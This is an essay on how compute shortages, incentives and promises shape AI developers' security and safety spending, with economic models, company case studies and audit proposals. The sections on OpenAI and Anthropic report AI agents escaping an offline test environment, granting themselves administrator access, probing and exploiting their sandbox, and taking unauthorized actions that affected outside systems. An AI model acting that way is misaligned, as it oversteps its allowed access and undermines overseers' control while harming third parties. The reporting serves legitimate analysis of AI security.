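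The model can include a compute shortage as a higher cost of security work. Suppose engineers could do twice as much good for the company by keeping its service running, so that each dollar of security work costs the company two dollars.

| Losses that count | Cost of security work | Best amount of work, at normal prices | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | Normal | $100,000 | 50% |
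| The company's own | Doubled | $41,000 | 71% |
| Everyone's | Normal | $300,000 | 25% |
| Everyone's | Doubled | $183,000 | 35% |

In this example, security suffers more from the company ignoring other people's losses than from the shortage. The shortage cuts the company's security work by 59 per cent, but even in normal times the company does only a third of what would be best for everyone.

A shortage can also make a break-in more expensive, because an hour of downtime loses more sales. If the company's expected loss doubles along with the cost of the work, the best amount of work stays at $100,000. That probably holds for attacks that interrupt the service, but the damage from stolen model weights depends much less on how busy the company was at the time.

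Gordon and Loeb are better known for finding that, in the two versions of their model, a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians later extended this limit to many more cases, though under some assumptions the best amount can approach the whole loss. Gordon and Loeb's university still offers the limit as a benchmark for budgets, according to Maryland Smith Research (2026). An AI developer should be careful with it, because in the example above the amount that is best for everyone is 75 per cent of the company's own expected loss.

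Gordon and Loeb say the model isn't meant for catastrophic losses. It also assumes that a company can buy security in small steps, which is roughly true of the lower RAND levels but not of an isolated research network. In the second version of the model, protecting very vulnerable information costs so much that the company's best choice is to spend nothing. A developer that thinks a foreign intelligence agency will get in despite any defenses could use this result as a reason not to try.

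They also mention that companies record most security spending as a running cost, even though it often resembles an investment. Stein expected managers under pressure to cut this kind of spending.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft is the best-documented case of a company neglecting security and then repairing it. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red, a program that copies itself between computers, infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many customers hadn't installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web-server software.

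On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told staff in a memo that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Windows division then stopped developing new software. Gates reported a year later that 8,500 engineers had spent ten weeks on security training and searching the existing code for flaws.

The work seems to have helped. By its own count, Microsoft issued fewer than half as many serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year as it had for Windows 2000. But two more worms spread through older Microsoft software in 2003. The company then moved engineers from the next version of Windows to a security update for Windows XP, and in 2004 it made a set of security checks mandatory for most of its products.

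Microsoft could afford to work on security when it neglected it, since it held more than $30 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2001. It had competed on features, and its customers bore most of the damage from the worms. Microsoft bore more of the loss once those customers had a reason to leave.

### A stolen key

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Secretary of Commerce. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that give access to accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It called the company's security culture "inadequate" and said Microsoft had drifted from the principles of Bill Gates's 2002 memo on security.

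The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it long before the break-in. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and it hadn't yet built an automatic system. It put keeping the service running ahead of routine upkeep, and nothing visible went wrong for two years. A customer, the State Department, noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. The Board found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, so industry-wide pressure alone doesn't explain the failure.

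Microsoft had begun a security programme in November 2023, a few months after the intrusion, and expanded it after the Board's report. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had 22 years earlier. This time the company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this was an attempt to reward the task that is harder to measure. By September 2024 Microsoft counted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme.

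### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

Anthropic strengthened its security in 2025, although no known theft had prompted it. Its safety policy required stronger protection for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on May 22, the company couldn't rule out that the model could do this, so it applied the stricter standard.

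Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. In a summary of its practices, Anthropic (2025) says it protects its models with "two-party controls", which prevent any employee from getting access alone, and inspects its suppliers. It also says it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights.

That limit works because model weights are large. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take 18 and a half days, giving the company much more time to notice. Text takes up so little space that the slower connection could still carry answers to about 6,000 users at once. The limit does hamper engineers who have a legitimate reason to move a model, for instance to a new data centre.

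But Anthropic had narrowed the standard eight days before the release. The old version covered employees who might try to steal the weights, while the new one covered only "basic insider risk", meaning people without access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic considered more sophisticated insiders and those working for a foreign state beyond the scope of this level, and it presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted this because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access. He suspected it might be a large share of the technical staff.

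RAND's experts would probably have agreed with him about insiders, whom they generally considered a significant source of risk. A company that has reached the third level of RAND's scheme can stop an insider as well as a criminal gang, so the narrower standard covers only part of that level.

Anthropic's case therefore supports two conclusions. A written rule tied to a release date can make a company improve its security before anything goes wrong. However, the company controls the rule, and the timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet by the release. There is no public evidence that a shortage of engineers or chips was the reason. Controls on people who work with the weights every day would have slowed research even if chips had been plentiful. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again.)

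### OpenAI stops training again

OpenAI's August 2026 measures failed within five weeks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on September 20 an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) was doing an information-search test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found a network service that would pass messages to the outside world and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

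By itself this did little harm, but it was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it tightened its security. The company acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and stopped training and testing its most capable models. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which carries a Reuters report, it resumed on October 1, after barring internet access for the training of these models. (Reuters dates the escape to September 2, but Kahn's account, which quotes OpenAI's technical report, makes September 20 far more likely.)

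OpenAI published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23. It describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation, which the company tested by having its strongest models look for ways out. The models found some, including new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. KSL reports that on October 22 two outside groups, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

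The testing used a lot of compute, and OpenAI had said in August that it expected models to do most security work soon. If OpenAI is right, security teams will have to compete with customers for chips, as safety researchers already do, and a chip shortage will no longer affect security mainly by keeping engineers busy. Security teams already compete for chips to run the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August.

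Similarly, Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, but by September 2 it had disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training because of concern about attacks by its own agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Whether this is neglect followed by repair

OpenAI made the repairs after the incidents. It is less clear whether the company had neglected the problem or its models had improved faster than its engineers expected. An environment that contained the models of 2025 might not contain those of 2026, even if the engineers had maintained it perfectly.

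There is some evidence that security work is neglected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signs of trouble before July's break-in. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment and exploit its weaknesses. In a separate test, a model gave itself administrator access with security material that earlier agents had left behind, which routine upkeep should remove.

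OpenAI also left some of its training unmonitored because it considered that training less risky. This was more a misjudgement of risk than a failure to keep up with known repairs. The September failure is harder to excuse, because in 2024 RAND had listed incorrect configuration among the standard routes into a system, and OpenAI had just spent weeks looking for such gaps.

Gordon, Loeb and a colleague argued in 2003 that a company may do well to hold back part of its security budget until a break-in shows where to spend it. This is reasonable when the early break-ins are small and the company notices them. Much of the damage from OpenAI's incidents, however, fell on other people, who had no say in whether the company waited. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and according to Kahn some of these incidents affected government websites in the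 United States and Australia and exposed private images from ChatGPT users.

Prevention might have paid even for OpenAI. Suppose 20 engineers could have found the September gap in three months, at a cost of $3 million. If the stoppage idled 50,000 chips for 11 days, and each chip could have earned $3 an hour, it cost about $40 million. The engineers' work would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a stoppage by eight percentage points. If each chip could have earned only $1 an hour, the stoppage would have cost $13 million, and the work would have had to lower the chance by 23 points. A shortage raises what chips can earn, so it strengthens the case for preventing a stoppage, provided that managers anticipate it.

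No public evidence shows that a compute shortage caused the lapses at OpenAI. Showing that would require records of security engineers moving to customer work before July, or of managers turning down requests to harden systems for lack of chips or staff. Microsoft's decision to stop replacing its keys after an outage is the clearest case of urgent work displacing security, but the pressure came from one failed procedure, not from too many customers. The Gates memo followed years in which Microsoft put features first, as a company competing for customers might do with or without a shortage.

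AI developers probably often neglect security until an incident and then fix it, but this pattern looks more common in public cases than it is. When engineers close a security gap before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to report and usually no news story. The public knows about Anthropic's security work before the release of Claude Opus 4 only because the company chose to describe it.

### New data centres and suppliers

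A shortage weakens security most clearly by making developers rent whatever capacity they can find. Each new site may need another copy of the model's weights, and it has its own staff, builders and suppliers. According to RAND, attackers could reach a model's weights through less secure copies, equipment at other locations and vendors with access to information, among other routes.

Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5 per cent with five sites and 18 per cent with 20. If the company opened the 15 new sites in a hurry and each of them has a 2 per cent chance instead, the total rises to 30 per cent. In practice the risks aren't independent, because one stolen password or software flaw may give access to several sites at once.

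One of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceX, also owns a rival AI developer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in late 2025 that a developer's model weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. He thought Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security standard, because a cloud provider's employees might be able to access the weights. No theft from any of Anthropic's suppliers is publicly known.

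A new supplier can also improve security. A large cloud company may protect its buildings better than a young AI developer could, and physical barriers and isolated networks cost less to build into a new data centre than to add to an old one. But a developer that needs the chips next month has little time to ask for changes, and a long contract may then commit the developer to the site.

When chips become easier to get, a developer can leave the sites with the weakest security. Anthropic may have reduced the number of places that hold its models when it gave up its older H200 chips, as long as someone deleted the weights before the next customer took over.

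## Which promises survive pressure

Anthropic tightened its security before releasing Claude Opus 4 because it had promised to, though it narrowed the promise eight days before the release. Companies usually make such promises when keeping them looks easy, but it gets harder later, when chips are scarce and customers are waiting.

### Why breaking a promise can look right

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice in advance but no longer the best when the time comes to act. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even to a government that knows exactly what it wants and how its actions will work.

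One of their examples is a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect them. But once the houses exist, it is better to protect them. People who foresee this build on the plain, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. A law against building there would have prevented the problem. Patents raise a similar difficulty. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

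Kydland and Prescott point out that a government can break its promises even if it considers the whole future at each step. When it makes a choice, it ignores how people's expectations of that choice affected what they did earlier, because those actions can no longer change.

### A promise of chips

Suppose a developer wants safety researchers to spend a year preparing an experiment that will need 10 million chip-hours the following year. The preparation costs $4 million in salaries, and the results would be worth $20 million to the company. If chips are plentiful when the experiment is due, the company rents them for $10 million. There is a one-in-four chance of a shortage, in which case the company would have to turn away $30 million of sales to run the experiment. The researchers have other job offers and will come only if they are at least 90 per cent sure of getting the chips.

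| Promise | Company's gain if chips are plentiful | Gain in a shortage | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one the researchers don't believe | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One the company has to keep | $6 million | –$14 million | $1 million |
| One the researchers believe but the company breaks in a shortage | $6 million | –$4 million | $3.5 million |

If a shortage begins after the researchers have done a year's work, the company is $10 million better off giving the chips to customers. Researchers who expect this take another job, and the company gains nothing, although a promise it couldn't break would have earned it $1 million on average. It would earn the most by fooling them, but that probably works only until the first shortage.

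Other people also rely on a promise long before a shortage makes it hard to keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A government may delay a law because companies have promised to restrain themselves.

### What a promise needs

The promise in this example can hold only if it states how many chip-hours the researchers will get and by when, and if someone whose career doesn't depend on the company's managers can see the chip records. A company that promises only "substantial compute" can deliver a tenth of what the researchers expected and still claim it kept its word.

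A company is likely to keep its promise only if breaking it costs more than the company would gain. If a chip-hour earns $3, the company gains $10 million by breaking the promise, so a $15 million penalty would be enough. If a chip-hour earned $5, the company would gain $30 million and still profit after paying the penalty. A fixed penalty therefore fails in the worst shortages. A duty to replace the missing chips at the market price would work better, because its cost rises with the shortage.

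Most promises also need an exception that the company can't use at will. "Unless business needs change" would cover every shortage. A fire at a data centre is a safer exception because the company doesn't choose when it happens. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge did badly on nearly all these points. It had no agreed method of counting, no outside observer and no penalty.

### Google's error budgets

Some Google teams use a rule that stops them from adding features when a service becomes unreliable. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a version for a game service. A service that should answer 99.9 per cent of requests correctly has an error budget of 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 errors if it receives a million requests in four weeks. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its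 target. Changes cause roughly 70 per cent of outages, so the halt removes the main cause of outages and frees engineers for repairs.

The factory managers whom Repenning and Sterman studied responded to falling output by neglecting maintenance. Under an error budget, engineers get more time for maintenance when reliability worsens, without having to argue for it.

An error budget can run out quickly. In one example from Google Cloud (2018), a service with a 99.9 per cent target uses half its monthly budget on everyday errors. If requests arrive evenly, a complete outage of 22 minutes uses up the other half. Google Cloud notes that a freeze on new features can be seen as a last resort.

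The rule does well on most of the tests. It specifies a number and a period, and software can count the errors. Its exceptions are fairly narrow. For example, a team can keep working on features if a company-wide network failure caused the outage. But disputes go to the chief technology officer, who may want the new feature. The company also sets the target, and lowering it from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent would allow five times as many errors.

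During a compute shortage, an error budget could even hurt safety research. An overloaded service fails more often, which uses up the budget, and taking chips from researchers may be the quickest way to reduce the failures. The budget protects customers from faults they can see, but not from an unpatched security gap, which produces no errors until someone exploits it.

### Money out of the owner's reach

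A nuclear power plant earns money for decades, then costs hundreds of millions of dollars to dismantle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to show in advance that they will be able to pay. Most do so with a trust fund that is separate from their other assets and outside their control, so an owner that has a bad year can't spend the money on something more urgent. The Commission sets a minimum amount by formula, and owners have to report on their funds at least every two years.

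The fund can still be too small. After the 2008 financial crash reduced the value of these investments, the Commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. The Commission can also relax the rules. In 2015 it allowed Entergy, the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant, to use part of that plant's fund to manage spent fuel, over the state's objections. Entergy at least had to ask permission in public, which a manager who moves chips between teams doesn't have to do.

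A similar cash fund at an AI developer would protect salaries better than experiments. With $30 million, it could rent 30 million chip-hours at $1 each, but only 10 million if the price tripled, and none if nobody had chips to spare. To protect experiments, the fund would also need to hold contracts for chips.

### Pay that arrives years later

Many companies pay executives partly in shares that they can't sell for several years. A manager who can't sell yet has less reason to make this quarter look good. In Stein's model of managers who inflate profits, with the same numbers as before, a manager who soon expects to sell 10 per cent of their shares turns down any investment that returns less than 83 per cent. If deferral reduces the 10 per cent to 2, the minimum return falls to 23 per cent.

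But the shares do vest eventually. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) examines what happens to investment in quarters when many of a chief executive's shares and options are due to vest. Companies set these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to reflect current business conditions.

When the amount vesting was one standard deviation larger, growth in investment (R&D plus net capital spending) was lower by 0.2 per cent of the company's assets, on an annual basis. That is $20 million at a company with $10 billion of assets, and equals 11 per cent of the average ratio of investment to assets. In the same quarters, companies gave more positive earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts.

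These cuts look like attempts by executives to raise the share price before they sell their shares, but *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) cautions that it is difficult to show that such cuts reduce a company's long-term value. An executive about to sell may also be quicker to cancel a bad project.

Deferred pay therefore seems to postpone the temptation more than remove it. Many small vesting dates should do less damage than one large one. Newly listed companies often bar staff from selling shares for several months, after which many can sell at once, so an AI developer's research budget would be worth watching around the time the ban ends.

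Deferral also protects only work that eventually raises the share price. An executive who must hold shares for ten years has good reason to fund custom chips and capability research, but little reason to prevent harm that would fall on other people.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. An executive said unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

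The old promise was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how its exception grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version, issued in October 2024, 16 months before Anthropic withdrew the promise, let the company lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That could easily happen in a race between several developers.

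Keeping the promise would also have greatly slowed development, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision. In his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. At that point, the old policy seemed to require protection against government-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar.

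Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, so the severe penalty for reaching one gave it a reason to decide that the model hadn't. Such penalties can make people measure less honestly, especially when a company does its own measuring.

The table compares the old promise with several that Anthropic has made since. Breaking any of them would mainly damage its reputation.

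| Promise | Amount and date | Who can check | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause without adequate safeguards (until February 2026) | Undefined for the higher danger levels | Mostly Anthropic | A rival with weaker safeguards |
| Keep existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | At least the level of 2025 | Anthropic, with some outside review | The board can change the policy |
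| Meet the goals on a public safety roadmap | Specific goals with target dates | Anthropic grades itself | The goals aren't binding |
| Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead | As long as necessary | Mostly Anthropic | Ends if the lead shrinks |
| Wait before using a new model in capability research | 14 days | Possibly evaluators working inside the company | The wait is an experiment |

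Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the roadmap goals "not hard commitments". They may still have some force, because people dislike missing a public deadline. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) without something like the old policy. Many busy teams had to cooperate, and a written goal gave them a reason to.

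One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to build, by January 1, 2027, its own method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on October 6. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and it had started with a technical plan that it expected to work. The goal did not require it to give up customers or delay a model.

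The new policy gives staff and outsiders more to examine. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had promised to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and the policy forbids contracts that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm is to check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good.

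Anthropic's policy does not fix how much the company spends on safety. It makes one official responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" without defining "sufficient". Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals at fairly low cost. They at first worried about losing the pause commitment, but came to prefer that the company be honest about what it would do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly thinks that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later.

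### Who could hold Anthropic to its word

Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors. The trustees can't veto a change themselves, so to stop one they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

The founders control just over half the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, they can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

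The founders' control helps long-term work only as long as they want it done. In a shortage, they could move chips from safety research to customers as freely as any other owner. To check whether they had, a trustee would need to know how many chips the researchers were supposed to have, and no public document gives that number.

Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public interest is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, people harmed by the company can't sue over a failure to balance these interests. Shareholders can, and at a listed company a group that owns $2 million of shares is enough. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

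### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions were that several leading developers in several countries stop under the same terms, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's position that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules.

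A promise to slow down once rivals have done so requires no action until they do. If two developers make this promise to each other, both can keep it forever without slowing down. A shared start date would solve that problem, but each would still have to trust the other.

Suppose a developer gains $2 billion if both slow down, compared with both racing, but loses $10 billion if it slows down and its rival secretly doesn't. It should slow down only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the rival will too. Even two sincere developers might not reach that level of confidence without inspectors. (The example leaves out the temptation to be the one that cheats.)

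Anthropic's policy contains a more useful conditional promise. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise therefore applies when delay would do the least harm to the company's competitive position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a developer with a large lead is also careful. But clear evidence about a rival's secret research will be hard to find, so the promise may never apply.

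By the autumn both companies had slowed some releases or paused some training, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's prospectus made clear the company would not slow development on its own.

A month later, Anthropic said it had done some of this alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of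 advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

This is the clearest evidence so far that Anthropic has delayed training for safety without an incident forcing it to, and the delay came about nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. A developer can evidently show more restraint than it is willing to promise. But outsiders learned of the delay from the company, can't tell when training would otherwise have started, and have no assurance that the company will wait next time.

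### What the law can enforce

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives some safety promises legal force. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about these risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

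A developer can rewrite its plan, though, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company that breaks its promise more than one that withdraws it. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note, so a breach of its better-known scaling policy isn't automatically a breach of the California law. The $1 million penalty is also small, since a developer with 100,000 chips would take in that much in about three hours and 20 minutes if each chip-hour earned $3.

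The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep their models secure. A code of practice describes how they can comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

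These duties come from the law, so a company can't cancel them by editing its own policy. But they concern risks and safeguards, not research budgets, so a developer that tests its current models properly could probably cut exploratory research without breaking either law.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. Such an inquiry can reveal internal records even if it never leads to a penalty.

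The Federal Trade Commission's record on privacy suggests how its power might work. In 2012 it finalized an order against Facebook over broken privacy promises, without a fine. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, after the agency found that it had violated the order. The order had made later broken promises much more expensive than the first. This approach would suit a false claim about how a chatbot protects customers' data better than a broken promise about research compute, which few customers consider when they choose a chatbot.

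Because it sold shares to the public, Anthropic also risks lawsuits from investors. A company is liable for important false statements in its share-sale documents even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. But investors can recover only their own losses, and a cut to safety research may raise profits for years before anything goes wrong. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements, such as a company's claim that it takes safety seriously. Lawyers therefore have reason to advise a company to promise little and list many risks.

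Someone harmed by an AI system might use a developer's broken promise in court as evidence of carelessness. Amodei wants such lawsuits to remain possible, arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### When a promise should bend

A firm promise can also protect the wrong work. Karnofsky thinks the old policy's focus on stolen model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect "the 'unsexy' side of security", the many small improvements that would help against all sorts of attack. Companies tend to skip this kind of upkeep under pressure anyway, and the policy may have left less effort for it by protecting a few visible projects.

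Anthropic's testing rules had a similar fault. The first policy required a full round of tests every three months, which led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so the company extended the interval to six months in 2024. It also dropped a rule setting the compute for drawing out a model's full abilities at 1 per cent, because new research can make such specific methods outdated.

Karnofsky wants companies to get as much safety as they can for the burden they place on the business. If a rule is very burdensome and brings little benefit, he expects staff to obey its letter and resent safety work in general. He has a point, but he helped write the policy he is defending, and a company under pressure can always find a promise that seems too burdensome.

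The example of the safety researchers supports part of his case. The promise that the company couldn't break was worth making only because a shortage was fairly unlikely. If the chance of one had been above 30 per cent, the company would have lost money on average and done better to promise nothing. AI developers have run short of compute so often since 2023 that many might reasonably expect a higher chance than that.

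A better exception would let the company postpone the experiment by a year in a shortage but require it to supply the researchers' chips then. Suppose the delay reduces the value of the results from $20 million to $15 million. If the shortage is over by then, the company gains $1 million in the bad case instead of losing $14 million. Its average gain rises to $4.75 million, more than it could have made by fooling the researchers.

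A promise can be firm without being permanent. Governments don't cancel patents once the inventor has done the work, for example, but let them expire. An AI developer could likewise promise its researchers a certain amount of compute for two years, then decide again.

A developer could also promise to give notice before it weakens a rule. Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a change on the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice, it could still drop a rule that had become pointless, but it could not announce a weaker rule eight days before a release and apply it to that release.

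## Reserving and auditing compute for safety

Promising compute to one research team protects only that team's project. Some researchers want rules that set how a developer divides all its chips, with outsiders checking the allocation.

### How much the proposals ask for

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This would fund work such as studying how models reach their decisions, testing them for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse.

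Budgets also cover salaries, so a developer could meet this target without giving safety a third of its research compute. Applying the target to compute would be a large change. If research takes 73 per cent of a developer's compute, a third of that is 24 per cent of the total, while Anthropic's safety work probably used a little over 4 per cent in July 2026.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed legal minimums for how developers use their compute in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers would have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. The group is confident that strict limits make sense once AI can do all of a software engineer's work. Until then, it would try out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent.

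ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would tie the 25 per cent to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The figure of 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where by ptd's account safety often takes 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital costs. That is weak evidence about how much compute AI safety researchers could use well. The other proposals don't derive their figures from measured results of safety research either.

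While the other proposals reserve compute for safety, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would limit capability research to 15 per cent of a developer's compute. It also explains in more detail than the others how to check that developers comply.

### Accounting for every chip

Under one plan, a developer first logs every job that runs on its chips. The log shows who ran the job, when, on what kind of chip and for how many chip-hours. For research jobs, it also includes the code and data, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer jobs, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the developer later trains on the results.

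People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.

Next, the developer weights each kind of chip by speed, because a new chip may do several times as much work as an old one. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old chips and 10,000 new ones that are three times as fast. If it gives all the old chips to safety research, that research has half the chips but only a quarter of the compute.

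The developer also counts idle chips, including spares, broken machines and new racks that it hasn't switched on. The categories then have to add up to all its compute, so it could hide a training run only by mislabeling it.

Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor verifies them. Each report would include an estimate of its own error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. Dean and Larsen want companies to first include these reports in the safety plans that California requires. Companies could later include them in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

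Their website gives an invented disclosure and shows how it might change if the company moved compute away from capability research:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

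In their blog post on the plan, Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think a year's delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on lasting rules. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

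They also expect their basic method to fail if companies are under strong pressure to cheat, but they think stronger audits could keep the error at about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent for capability research might be using 21 per cent. The error would be larger than the 4 per cent for other research in the invented disclosure, so the audit couldn't show that safety researchers had received any compute. Audits with this much error would be much better for enforcing a cap on a large use of compute than a minimum for a small one.

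### Why a cap may not protect safety research

A cap on capability research frees chips but doesn't determine who gets them. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips has to cut capability research from 64,000 chips to 15,000. During a shortage, managers could give all 49,000 freed chips to customers and leave safety research with the few thousand it had before. The cap might still help safety research indirectly, because so many extra chips could end the shortage and make safety experiments easier to justify.

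A minimum for safety has the opposite gap, because it doesn't specify which other uses must give up chips. In Gan's model of three rival developers, a higher safety minimum led the developers to cut service to customers and expand capability research. The AI Futures Project closes both gaps by setting minimums for both customers and safety.

A tax would leave companies more choice. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a 2026 forum post, combines a hard cap on research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. But a tax fixed in dollars would have less effect in a shortage, when customers pay more for compute. A tax of $1 per chip-hour raises the full cost of using that hour for research by 83 per cent if customers would have paid $1.20 for it, but by only 33 per cent if they would have paid $3.

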